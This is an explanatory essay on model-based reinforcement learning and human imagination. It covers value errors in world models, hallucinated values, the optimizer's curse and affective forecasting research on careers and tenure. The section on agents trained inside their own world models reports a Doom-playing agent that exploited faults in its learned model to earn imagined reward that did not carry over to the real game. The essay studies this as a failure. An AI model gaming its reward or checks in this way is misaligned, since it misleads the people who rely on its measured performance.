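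Not every mistake matters, of course. If the student gets the colour of the ship wrong, her estimate of the career stays the same. A result called the simulation lemma limits how far errors in a world model can distort a value. It assumes that the rewards are known exactly and lie between 0 and R. It also assumes that at each step the model puts at most a share ε of the probability on the wrong next places, a measure called total variation. For a fixed way of choosing actions, the error in value is then at most:

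γεR/(1 − γ)²

A place is worth at most R/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of receiving R at every step forever. At a single step, the model can move a share ε of the probability from the best place to the worst, which changes the expected value of the next place by at most εR/(1 − γ). Because that place is one step away, the change is multiplied by γ. The model can make the same error at every later step, so the discounted sum of the errors is at most γεR/(1 − γ)².

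With ε at 0.01 and R at 1, the limits are:

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Limit from the formula | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |

The last column comes from Lobel and Parr (2024), *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They point out that the standard formula lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. Their formula avoids this double counting.

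They also give an example that reaches the worst case exactly. A place gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the world model wrongly predicts a 1% chance at each step of falling into a place that gives none and has no way out. With a γ of 0.99, the first place is worth 100, but its value under the model is about 50, because the error acts like extra discounting. The reverse mistake is just as large: a model that omits a real 1% risk can produce a value of 100 for something worth about 50. The student would make this kind of mistake if she overlooked a small yearly risk of having to leave research.

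Errors in predicted reward grow more slowly than errors in predicted steps. If the model predicts every step correctly but overstates each reward by 0.01, the total error at a γ of 0.99 is only 1 out of a possible 100. But a person's errors in predicting how things will feel may be much larger.

These limits describe the worst case, and most errors do far less damage. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a related limit for world models that predict a situation slightly different from the correct one. The actual error never exceeded the limit in 525 simulated cases, and in the median case the limit was about 65 times the actual error.

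Timor and colleagues also show that random errors in imagined reward average out over many imagined runs, but a bias in favour of certain actions remains. If the student's daydreams are sometimes too cheerful and sometimes too gloomy, averaging a hundred of them may give her a fair estimate, but if she always leaves out the seasickness, averaging won't correct the error.

### Values borrowed from places that don't exist

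Sutton's agent could record every step it had seen in the maze, so its world model soon became exact. In a larger world, an agent has to generalise from what it has seen, so it may imagine places that don't exist.

Suppose place 1 in the earlier corridor has a door painted on the wall. Every other door has led to a room, so the world model predicts a room behind this one. The agent gives any place it has never visited a starting value of 1. An imagined backup then gives walking through the door a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while walking down the corridor to the real reward is worth only 0.656, so the agent walks into the wall. It is still at place 1, which it now values at 0.9, so the value of trying the door falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But unless the world model learns that the door is fake, the next imagined backup raises the value to 0.9 again. The agent can never enter the room, so no real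 experience corrects the room's value.

Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call this kind of value hallucinated. They hypothesize that agents learn worse when they update the values of real places from the values of imagined ones. They tested this in a 42-by-42 grid with a reward in the middle and a border that the agent could not enter. They deliberately gave the agent a world model that allowed moves into the border, and set all starting values to 1.

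One experiment compared five versions of Dyna over 250,000 steps. Three of them could update the value of a real square from the value of an imagined one, and these soon stopped improving. The squares beside the border had gained high values, so the agents kept heading for the border instead of the reward. The other two versions updated squares only from the values of real ones, and they collected much more reward.

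The researchers' preferred remedy is for the agent to imagine backwards from a real place. The agent pictures a place it could have come from and updates that place's value from the real place's value. Then it pictures an even earlier place and updates its value directly from the same real place, counting the rewards along the way. If an imagined place doesn't exist, its value may be wrong, but the agent doesn't use that value to update any real place. But an agent that imagines a shortcut through a wall will still overrate the place behind the wall.

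Working backwards is not enough by itself, since one of the three versions that failed also worked backwards. It updated each place's value from the place it had just imagined, so an imagined path could pass through the border and carry the border's value back to a real square.

The grid shows that hallucinated values can ruin learning, but not how often they do, because the researchers built in both the fault and the tempting border. They therefore ran three standard tests with world models learned from data and random starting values. In two of them, catching falling objects and crossing a field of puddles, the three vulnerable versions did worse than an agent that imagined nothing. In the third, balancing a pole, two of the three did better than that agent. The preferred remedy did best in all three tests when the world model stayed fixed, but it also spreads rewards over many steps at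 once, which could explain part of its advantage.

Letting the world model learn during the task didn't reliably solve the problem. Aminmansour and colleagues point out that an agent goes to places it overvalues, where it can discover its mistake, but stays away from places it undervalues. Similarly, if the student wrongly imagines that laboratory work is unbearable, she may never enter a laboratory and find out that she likes it.

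### Why the best-looking option is usually overrated

Picking the option with the highest estimate leads to overestimation even when nobody imagines an impossible place. Suppose five careers would each be worth 50 to the student. Her estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The career that looks best will have an average estimate of 61.6, so she should expect it to fall short by 11.6. The average shortfall is 8.5 with three careers and 15.4 with ten.

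Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it is general. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best, and that second estimate is right on average. Because the winner can't be worth more than the best option, its estimate is on average at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

The effect is smaller when one option is clearly better, because errors then decide the winner less often. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper puts the expected disappointment at 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The paper had originally printed 0.22. Errors that affect all the options equally also matter less for this effect. If the student overrates every scientific career by the same amount, she will be disappointed, but the error won't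 change which one she picks.

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) emphasises that the choice itself may still be good. The student loses nothing by picking any of five equally good careers. The inflated estimate does harm when she uses it for something else, such as deciding how many years of training the career is worth. The post also explains that when one decision leads to another, overestimating the later choice makes the earlier one look better too. A Dyna agent that values each place by its best-looking action can therefore pass such errors back along a whole path.

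Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose careers are worth 50 to the student on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and her errors also have a standard deviation of 10. She should then move each estimate halfway towards 50, so an estimate of 70 becomes 60. If those assumptions are right, she will no longer be disappointed on average. But it is difficult to know what to assume, as Ben-Haim (2019) notes in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*.

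### Agents trained inside their own world models

An agent that searches hard for imagined reward can also find and exploit faults in its world model. *World Models* (2018), by Ha and Schmidhuber, reports an early case. The agent had to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. The researchers trained a world model on 10,000 rounds of random play, then trained the agent entirely inside the game the model generated.

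In some early runs, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent could move so that it vanished. Nothing of the kind was possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied how much randomness the world model added to its predictions:

| Randomness | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
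|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest randomness setting, the agent scored almost perfectly in imagination but did no better in the real game than an agent that moved at random, which averaged 210. The imagined monsters had stopped shooting. More randomness made the world model's faults harder to exploit, until the imagined game became too difficult to learn from. The real scores varied widely between rounds, so the best setting is uncertain, but the agent clearly failed in the real game at low settings.

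Later agents have learned much harder tasks in imagination. Obtaining a diamond in Minecraft, another video game, requires gathering materials and making tools, and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer, an agent trained on imagined runs, was the first to learn to obtain diamonds from scratch, without human data or a specially designed series of lessons. Dreamer kept playing the real game as it learned, so it could correct its world model.

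*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play. It had no access to the game during training, so it could not correct errors in its world model by playing. In 1,000 one-hour test rounds, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. The strongest comparison agent, which used a large pretrained model to copy human play, made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Imagined training therefore improved on imitation, and the improvement was greater for the harder items.

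Dreamer 4 was prompted with one item at a time, so it did not have to imagine the whole route to a diamond at once. Its model of reward was learned from recordings that showed when players had succeeded. Its world model could use only the last 9.6 seconds as context. Within those limits it was fairly accurate, and a human playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with five in the best earlier model tested. That earlier model tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks.

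Training inside a world model helps robots too, even though the model can predict successes that don't happen. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a video model that showed a robot grasping an object when the real robot missed it. The team trained robot control programs inside a similar model. Across four sets of simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. Training directly on the same number of runs, without a world model, raised it only to 44.6%. On physical robots, the success rate rose from 51% to 80% with one arm and from about 16% to 29% with another that was harder to control precisely. However, each task was short and took place on a table.

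### Keeping imagined training accurate

The simplest safeguard is to keep imagined runs short and start them from real situations. At the 5% error rate used earlier, a five-step run is free of errors 77% of the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, describes short runs as a compromise, because longer runs can connect an action with a more distant result but give errors more time to build up. Dreamer 4 started its imagined runs from recorded play. Jiang and colleagues started some of theirs near moments when the robot usually failed, which raised the success rate on two sets of tasks from 79.7% to 82.5%.

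In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), robots learned more from longer imagined runs than from shorter ones, at least within the range tested, possibly because longer runs more often reached a success to learn from. Those runs used a model trained to resist the build-up of errors, whereas a weaker model's predictions were badly corrupted by step 100 in all three of the long tasks shown.

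Researchers can also train several world models separately, as an ensemble, and compare their predictions. Disagreement is a sign that the agent has reached an unfamiliar situation, and a pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty from the imagined reward there. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests of such a penalty with a simulated four-legged robot. Without the penalty, the robot earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain situations. A stronger penalty reduced the imagined reward and brought it closer to the reward in the simulator.

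A pessimistic agent may never try something better, because it assigns lower value to everything unfamiliar. If the student did this, she would probably prefer any job she had already seen up close. Some researchers therefore try to do without pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses an ensemble of 100 models, where an earlier method used five, and limits how far the predicted situation can move at each step.

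None of these methods replaces fresh experience. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that are missing from the data its world model learned from. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, success in imagination kept rising while success in the actual tasks lagged behind. Collecting 1,000 new runs with the improved agent and retraining the world model narrowed the gap. The source of the data mattered as well as the amount. On two sets of tasks, with 2,500 runs in total, the success rate was 82.5% when 1,000 of the runs came from the improved agent and 77.5% when all of them came from the original.

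Imagined training has worked best where the agent has plenty of data about similar situations, can recognise success and can break the task into short stretches. The student's situation is less favourable because she can't begin an imagined run from the fourth year of her doctorate, which she hasn't reached, and collecting data about it would take years. A summer on a survey boat would at least give her some real experience of the work on which to base her world model.

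### Which of these failures a brain should share

Any learner that bases predictions on its own predictions will accumulate errors, so a brain should too. How fast they accumulate depends on the size of the steps. If the student imagines ten yearly steps and gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole path will be right about 60% of the time. If the student imagines the same ten years in weekly steps, with the same error rate per step, the whole path will almost never be right. But a year is harder to predict than a week, so larger steps help only if the error rate per step doesn't rise too much.

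A brain should also be prone to biased imagined reward, because imagining a scene repeatedly doesn't reveal what the scene leaves out. The optimizer's curse is more general because it doesn't require imagination. It affects anyone who picks the highest of several uncertain estimates and takes it at face value. A brain could reduce the curse by giving less weight to its less reliable estimates.

Hallucinated values depend much more on the algorithm. Mattar and Daw's agent replays only individual steps that it treats as past experience, so it would not invent the room behind the painted door. An agent that gave unfamiliar places a value of zero might imagine the room without being drawn to it. A brain is vulnerable if it stores values for imagined situations and uses them to update real ones. Benoit and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can do something similar, since participants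 came to like real places more after imagining meetings there. But those places and people were familiar, so the experiment doesn't show that the value of an invented place would spread too.

If a brain stores the result of a simulation, the stored value can also outlast the mistake behind it. The student may find her degree as attractive as before, even after she learns that there are hardly any jobs for expedition leaders.

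People probably exploit faults in their world models less thoroughly than the agent in the Doom experiment did. That agent practised repeatedly for the highest score, and it could use the world model's internal state, which contains more information than a player of the real game sees. Someone who daydreams about a career a few dozen times explores far fewer possibilities. She may still favour the scenes she enjoys, and if she learns mainly from those, the value she assigns to the career will rise because of what she chose to imagine.

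## Do people misjudge the careers they imagine?

When the student pictures a survey ship and likes what she sees, she is also predicting how she would feel on board. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. They can measure how far off an imagined reward was by asking people for a forecast and later asking how they actually feel.

### From scene to forecast

In 2007 the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described how people make these forecasts. Someone simulates an event, has a small emotional reaction to the simulation, and uses that reaction to predict how she will feel during the real event. If she feels anxious when she imagines a colonoscopy, she expects to feel anxious during the procedure. The forecast is reliable only if the imagined event affects her as the real one will and everything else that affects her mood is the same at both times.

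The experiment by Dabas and colleagues likewise used people's reactions to imagined meetings as the reward. But a forecast is a belief a person can state, whereas a backup changes a stored value that she may be unable to put into words. Errors in forecasts are therefore evidence about learned value only if the same reaction produces both the forecast and the value.

Gilbert and Wilson list four faults in simulations. One is that simulations are unrepresentative, because people build them from the memories that come to mind most easily. When people who had missed trains imagined missing another, they tended to recall their worst experience and so overestimated how bad the next one would be.

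Simulations are also essentialised, meaning they contain what defines an event and little else. Someone who imagines a night at the theatre pictures the stage but not the search for a parking space. People leave out more of these details when the event is further in the future. In one study, people expected to choose an interesting lecture in an inconvenient place over a boring one nearby if the lectures were a year away, but the nearby one if the lectures were the next day.

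Simulations are abbreviated, because people imagine only a few moments of an event, usually early ones. Strong feelings tend to fade, so a forecast based on the first day will usually be too extreme for the three-hundredth day. Finally, simulations are decontextualised, because people react to them in their present state. For example, hungry people overestimate how much they will like spaghetti for breakfast the next day.

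| Fault | In the student's daydream | Where the error lies |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative | Every day at sea resembles the best day of a school trip | World model |
| Essentialised | She counts whales but never enters the data | World model |
| Abbreviated | She pictures her first week on board and not her third year | World model, and an evaluator that treats the first reaction as lasting |
| Decontextualised | She is warm, rested and on dry land as she imagines it | Evaluator |

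### Professors and tenure

*Immune Neglect* (1998) reports the best-known test of career forecasts. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues surveyed current and former assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin about tenure, the decision that gives an academic a permanent post. Thirty-three current assistant professors predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be in general in each of the ten years after getting tenure or failing to get it. Forty-seven people who had got tenure and 20 who had failed to get it used the same scale to report how happy they were.

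| Years since the decision | Outcome | Average forecast | Average actual happiness | People reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| 1–5 | No tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| 6–10 | Tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 | 22 |
| 6–10 | No tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |

For the first five years, the assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points, but former assistant professors who had received tenure and those who hadn't differed by only about 0.5. The assistant professors' forecasts for the following five years were accurate.

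The figure for recent failures comes from seven people, so a true difference of nearly two points would still fit the data. The forecasts and the reports also came from different people. Those who most dreaded failure may have worked hardest to avoid it, in which case the group without tenure would mostly be people who cared less. One archive of happiness research leaves out Gilbert and colleagues' results because it does not accept their measure of happiness as valid. That seems harsh, since their single question correlated at 0.83 or more with two longer questionnaires.

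Gilbert and colleagues dealt with self-selection by following the same people before and after an election for governor of Texas. They reached 25 voters again a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate had predicted an average happiness of 4.07 but reported 5.33. They had also come to think better of the winner, who had not yet taken office, although they had not expected their opinion to change. The researchers suggest that people underestimate their ability to rationalise a disappointment.

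The student, however, is imagining a success. The first three studies in *Immune Neglect* covered romance, tenure and the election. People clearly overestimated how long bad outcomes would affect them (an average correlation of about 0.4) but hardly overestimated the effect of good ones (0.02 to 0.12). Tenure was an exception, since assistant professors overestimated how happy it would make them in the first five years. If the general pattern applies to the student, she may misjudge failure more than success. She might stay on an unsuitable course because she imagines that leaving it would make her miserable for years.

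### How much of the error comes from the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that these studies exaggerate people's mistakes. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" afterwards. Later, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Participants may take the first question to mean how they will feel about the event, so the two answers may measure different things.

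They tested this with 394 American students before the 2008 presidential election. The students predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Half predicted how they would feel in general and half how they would feel about the result, but their predictions were almost identical. After the election, students who reported how they felt in general had made forecasts that were too extreme. Supporters of John McCain, who lost, had overestimated their unhappiness by 1.44 standard deviations. Among students who reported how they felt about the result, McCain's supporters had been about right and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted.

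In a second study, at least three-quarters of the students asked to predict their general happiness said afterwards that they had taken the question to be about the election result. In a third study, students predicted their reaction to an exam grade, and their predictions were more moderate when two extra questions made the meaning clearer. For example, the average prediction for a grade higher than expected fell from 8.44 to 7.38 on a nine-point scale.

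Levine and colleagues also combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. When researchers asked people after a delay how they felt in general, as in the tenure study, people had overestimated their emotions by 0.80 standard deviations. When the delayed question was about the event itself, the overestimate was 0.37. When researchers asked immediately, the overestimate was 0.16 for feelings in general and close to zero for feelings about the event.

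Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis left out studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies badly, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Levine, Lench and colleagues responded in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) by comparing the results under their own choices and under Wilson and Gilbert's. Excluding the conditions meant to reduce the error raised the figure for delayed questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53. Wilson and Gilbert's recoding raised the figure for immediate questions about the event from about zero to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

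The meta-analysis is therefore shaky evidence that people accurately predict their feelings about an event, because the result depends heavily on how researchers code a few studies. Levine and colleagues consider their own experiments, such as the one on the election, the strongest evidence that people predict these feelings accurately. There is firmer evidence that the usual procedure inflates the error. Errors were largest under both sets of coding choices when researchers asked about general feelings after a delay, and clearer questions made the students' forecasts more moderate.

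Levine and colleagues added an experiment in which people read a newspaper article about a child's death. People who had seen only a summary predicted how bad they would feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who read the article and rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Those who watched a neutral two-minute video before answering averaged 2.93, so much of the feeling had faded within two minutes once people had something else to attend to.

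This matters for the student whichever side is right. On most afternoons of her working life, she will be thinking about a spreadsheet or lunch, not about being a marine biologist. To choose well, she needs to know how she would feel on those afternoons, but her daydream shows her how she feels when she is thinking about the career. A researcher can reword a question to make this distinction clear, but a Dyna-like backup involves no question, so it would update the stored value with whatever feeling the scene produced.

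### What people expect of a job

Some employers try to correct applicants' forecasts with a realistic job preview, often a film or booklet, which shows the dull and unpleasant parts of a job along with the attractive ones. If people leave jobs because they expected too much, previews should reduce turnover by lowering expectations. Jean Phillips's 1998 meta-analysis of 40 studies found that previews lowered both expectations and turnover, but the effect on turnover was small.

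Previews may also work by making the employer seem honest, which a later meta-analysis by David Earnest and colleagues found was the main way they reduced turnover. If so, the studies of previews are weak evidence that inflated expectations make people quit.

New employees who say a job has met their expectations tend to be more satisfied. John Wanous and colleagues combined 31 studies in 1992 and found that met expectations had a correlation of about 0.4 with job satisfaction, but only about 0.2 with staying in the job. Many such studies ask people to recall their expectations after they have started work. Someone who dislikes her job may then decide she had expected better, even if she had expected little.

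There is little direct evidence about imagined careers. The assistant professors already knew what academic work was like and had to predict their reaction to a single decision. Job previews reach people about to start work, often within weeks. The student is judging an occupation she has never practised and would enter after ten years of training, so these studies don't measure how large her error is likely to be.

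### One stranger's report

People can ask someone who has had an experience instead of imagining it themselves. In 2009, Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues compared the two methods using speed dates. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Some women first saw his photograph and a profile he had written, so they could imagine meeting him. Others saw only how much one other woman, a stranger to them, had enjoyed her date with him.

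The women who relied on the stranger's report made errors about half as large, on average, as the women who simulated from the photograph and profile. Even so, most of the women believed that the photograph and profile would be the better guide. We can treat the extra error as the accuracy lost by simulating when a report is available. The loss here was large, although the women who simulated had far more detail to work with.

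Relying on imagination instead of another person's report could reduce accuracy less for careers than for dates. Each woman met the same man as the woman whose report she saw, on the same kind of five-minute date, and the two women were probably similar in age and background. A fifty-year-old marine biologist may have entered the field when jobs were easier to find, and she may not get seasick. She also stayed in the field. The student would learn more by asking several people who started the training, including some who quit.

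### Choices that change the person who chooses

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that people cannot work out the value of some choices by imagining them. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned any other way. For instance, a person has to eat durian to know what it tastes like. Some experiences also change what a person cares about most. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both, and her main example is having a first child.

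The usual advice for a difficult choice is to estimate how good each outcome would be, multiply by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul objects that a person facing a transformative choice can't estimate how good the outcome would be for her, because she doesn't yet know what it is like. If the experience will also change her preferences, it is unclear whether she should judge it by her current preferences or her future ones. Paul suggests she instead decide whether she wants to discover the new life, whatever it turns out to be like.

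It is debatable whether ten years of scientific training is transformative in this sense. It probably changes people less abruptly than parenthood does, and the student can leave partway through. But she can't easily imagine what it is like to work on one problem for four years, and by the end she may care about things that would bore her now.

One reply to Paul is that the student can rely on testimony. She doesn't need to know what the work is like to learn that most people like her were glad they chose it, just as the women could predict their enjoyment from a single number. This is a strong reply to the first half of Paul's argument but a weaker one to the second, because the people who say they are glad have already changed, and their satisfaction may be partly a result of the change.

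Another reply is that people can imagine part of an unfamiliar experience by building on familiar ones. The philosopher Amy Kind defends a similar view. It fits the evidence on recombination in the hippocampus, and the student has some relevant experiences to build on. She has been tired, has had a school experiment fail, and has spent a week on a single piece of coursework. But four years of research may not feel like a long series of such weeks, and she would have to try doing research to find out.

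The decision theorist Richard Pettigrew addresses the change in preferences in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that a person should give a weight to the values of each of her past, present and future selves, then combine them. Suppose the student now rates life as a marine biologist at 8 and life as a lawyer at 5, but would rate marine biology at 6 after becoming a marine biologist and law at 7 after becoming a lawyer. Suppose also that she gives her past selves no weight. If she weights her present and future selves equally, marine biology wins by 7 to 6. If she gives her future self 90% of the weight, law wins by 6.8 to 6.2.

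The method shows exactly what the selves disagree about, but the choice now depends on the weights, which no discovery about marine biology would settle. She also has to estimate her future ratings, and for that she needs testimony or some other evidence.

### Knowing what one values without a forecast

The student may be able to know that she values the sea even if she is bad at predicting her feelings. Craciun (2024), in *What is the role of affective forecasting in knowing what we value?*, defends this view against Uku Tooming and Kengo Miyazono. All three assume that valuing something involves emotional dispositions, such as joy when it flourishes and worry when it is in danger. Tooming and Miyazono infer that knowing what we value requires predicting how we would feel.

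Tooming and Miyazono give the example of Katherine, who wonders whether she values having another baby. She lingers over her son's outgrown clothes, envies a pregnant acquaintance, and concludes that she does. When the baby arrives, she feels only disappointment. Tooming and Miyazono conclude that she needed evidence about her future feelings as well as her present ones.

Craciun replies that the example shows only that Katherine's evidence fell short. A traveller who has read a station clock can no longer rely on it once a passerby says most of the clocks there are stuck, but clocks in general are still good evidence of the time. She also argues that forecasts add nothing new, because people base them on what they already know about the past and present. In her view, the harder problem is knowing which feelings count as evidence. Katherine treats envy of other mothers, but not awe at dinosaurs,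 as evidence about whether she wants a baby, because she already has a theory about what such feelings mean. If the theory is wrong, she will misread even an accurate feeling.

The student's pleasure when she imagines the ship could mean that she values research, or that she would like a holiday. To find out which, she could replace the research with a cruise and check whether she still enjoys the scene, rather than having more of the same daydreams.

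The claim that forecasts add nothing is less convincing. On Gilbert and Wilson's account, a simulation can produce reactions that a person could not have described in advance, even if the scene contains only things she already knows. The student might imagine three weeks in a shared cabin and discover that the thought makes her uneasy.

Even if Craciun is right, her argument concerns what the student values now. Someone can value the oceans deeply and still dislike the job of studying them. A mistaken forecast of the student's feelings matters a great deal if she wants a life she will enjoy, but less if she wants to protect the oceans whether or not she enjoys the work.

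### From the daydream to the desk

Suppose marine biologists in the student's field work 46 weeks a year, six of them at sea and 40 at a desk. On a scale from 0 to 10, she gives an imagined week at sea an 8. A real one would be worth 6 to her, because she gets seasick. A week at the desk would be worth 5. She is also considering teaching, which she correctly values at 5.5.

Her first error is to picture only the ship, which leads her to value the whole career at 8. Her second error is in her reaction to the scene, because she feels well as she imagines the deck. Both errors favour marine biology when she chooses it over teaching. If she has compared many careers, the optimizer's curse makes it even more likely that she has overestimated the one she chose.

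| What she has corrected | Her value for the career |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| The seasickness | 6 |
| The share of desk work | 5.4 |
| Both | 5.1 |

A summer on a survey boat would reveal the seasickness, but marine biology would still look better than teaching. A month in the office where the scientists analyse their data would lower her estimate of marine biology further, enough to make teaching look better. In this example she would learn more in the office, although the boat is more tempting because it resembles the daydream. She could also ask a marine biologist how the weeks divide between the boat and the office, without trying either.

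Being told would correct her calculation at once, but perhaps not her attraction to the ship. If her stored value started at 8 and moved a tenth of the way towards 5.4 each time she imagined a typical week, it would still be about 6.3 after she had imagined ten. She would know that teaching suited her better but still feel drawn to the ship.

Neither trial would show her how her tastes might change. If a week at the desk was worth 6 to her by her third year, because she had come to enjoy analysing data, the career would also be worth 6 and she would have been right to choose it. A month in the office would be too short to show this, but scientists who once disliked the desk work could tell her whether they grew to like it.

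## How far into the future can imagined evaluation reach?

Scientists who came to enjoy desk work can advise the student because they have already lived through those years. Nobody has lived in the world of 300 years from now, yet people have strong feelings about it. They must be reacting to something they can picture today, and what they can picture changes as the date gets further away.

### Details fade more than feelings

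D’Argembeau and Van der Linden (2004), in *Phenomenal Characteristics Associated with Projecting Oneself Back into the Past*, asked 40 students to imagine one good and one bad event in the coming year, and one of each five to ten years ahead. The students pictured each event for a minute with their eyes closed, then rated it from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

| | Good event, within a year | Good event, in 5–10 years | Bad event, within a year | Bad event, in 5–10 years |
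|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory detail | 4.12 | 3.92 | 3.82 | 3.15 |
| Clarity of location | 4.43 | 4.22 | 4.50 | 3.73 |
| Clarity of time of day | 4.40 | 3.75 | 3.88 | 3.00 |
| Sense of living through it | 4.93 | 4.35 | 4.68 | 3.98 |
| Intensity of emotion | 6.05 | 6.43 | 6.43 | 6.48 |

The distant events were vaguer, but the emotions were no weaker. The evidence for good future events alone is limited, because good events lost little sensory detail and the researchers tested the effect of distance on memories and imagined events together.

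The students also imagined different kinds of events depending on how far ahead they looked. More than half of the good events in the coming year were successes at school or work, while the later ones were mostly weddings, children and successes at work. A wedding is more emotional than an exam, which may be why the feelings stayed strong for distant events. Still, if a brain uses such feelings as rewards, a vague scene could change a stored value as much as a detailed one.

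Distance in time may matter mainly because distant events tend to involve unfamiliar things. In a later study, *Predicting the phenomenology*, D'Argembeau and Van der Linden found that vividness depended largely on how familiar the imagined place, people and objects were. *Selective effects of focusing on spatial details in episodic future thinking* reports that among 54 people, those who included more spatial detail had more vivid scenes, while closeness in time was linked to a stronger sense of control and a firmer intention to take part. The student can probably picture her parents' kitchen in ten years more clearly than a ship's laboratory next month.

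Not every kind of detail fades with distance. In *The role of temporal distance of the events on the spatiotemporal dynamics*, 16 people rated far-future events lower on average than near ones for spatial detail (6.49 against 7.34) and temporal detail (4.45 against 5.88), but higher for phenomenal detail, roughly what an event would be like to experience (7.14 against 6.18).

People say they can't picture the future beyond a certain point. Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006), in *Cognitive representations of the future*, surveyed 572 people from 24 countries online. The word "future" made them think of a time 15 years away on average (the median was 10), and their ability to imagine the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years. People who answer a survey about the future may well think about it more than most. In the Institute for the Future's *Survey Finds Majority of Americans Don’t Think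 about the Future* (2017), more than half of over 2,800 American adults said they rarely or never thought about the far future, though they may still be able to imagine it.

If the student's imagination reaches only 20 years ahead, she can picture herself up to age 37. By then she would have been a marine biologist for about ten years, with perhaps thirty more to go.

### Judging distant events by their general features

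According to construal-level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope introduced in 1998, people represent a distant event by a few general features and a near one by its concrete details. They think of a wedding next year as a celebration of a couple's love, but if the wedding is tomorrow, they think about what to wear and how to get there. The value of a distant event should therefore come mostly from its general features. This could explain why people expected to choose the interesting but inconvenient lecture only when it was a year away. *Improving Temporal Consistency of Preferences* describes similar findings, in which people gave more weight to a radio's sound quality and less to its timer when they thought abstractly.

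In one of the original experiments, 32 people imagined doing 19 everyday things either tomorrow or next year, and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For example, locking a door could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Those who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations.

Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated this experiment with 2,941 people as part of a project in 78 laboratories. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original effect. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 published studies of the theory failed to replicate when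 researchers repeated them with larger samples.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory, criticising the 78-laboratory project for inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study, both of which found an effect of time. Inattention probably doesn't fully explain the project's result, because the estimate stayed at 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues excluded everyone who had failed a comprehension check.

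In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood found a larger effect of 0.28 standard deviations in a preregistered study of 485 students. The students first spent a minute imagining their life on the date in question, which may have made the distance feel more real. But the paper also lists an unpublished experiment with 897 people that found the opposite effect. Distance in time may make people think slightly more abstractly, but the evidence doesn't support an effect of the original size.

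Whether the theory is right matters less for the very distant future. The theory concerns details that people could picture but leave out because an event is far away. Nobody knows the details of a society 300 years from now, so people have to judge it by its general features either way.

### A just society in 300 years

Byrnes suggests in *Valence & Normativity* that a general concept, such as capitalism or ice cream, takes on a positive or negative value from the thoughts it has been part of, and that the brain then uses this value as a rule of thumb. The more a plan or an imagined future resembles a concept with a positive value, the more attractive it is. Byrnes thinks people need such rules because they have to judge plans and futures that are new to them.

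The rules are least reliable for large, vague concepts. Byrnes and a friend tend to agree about specific economic policies, even though capitalism has a good tone for him and a bad one for his friend. They mostly differ over what counts as capitalism.

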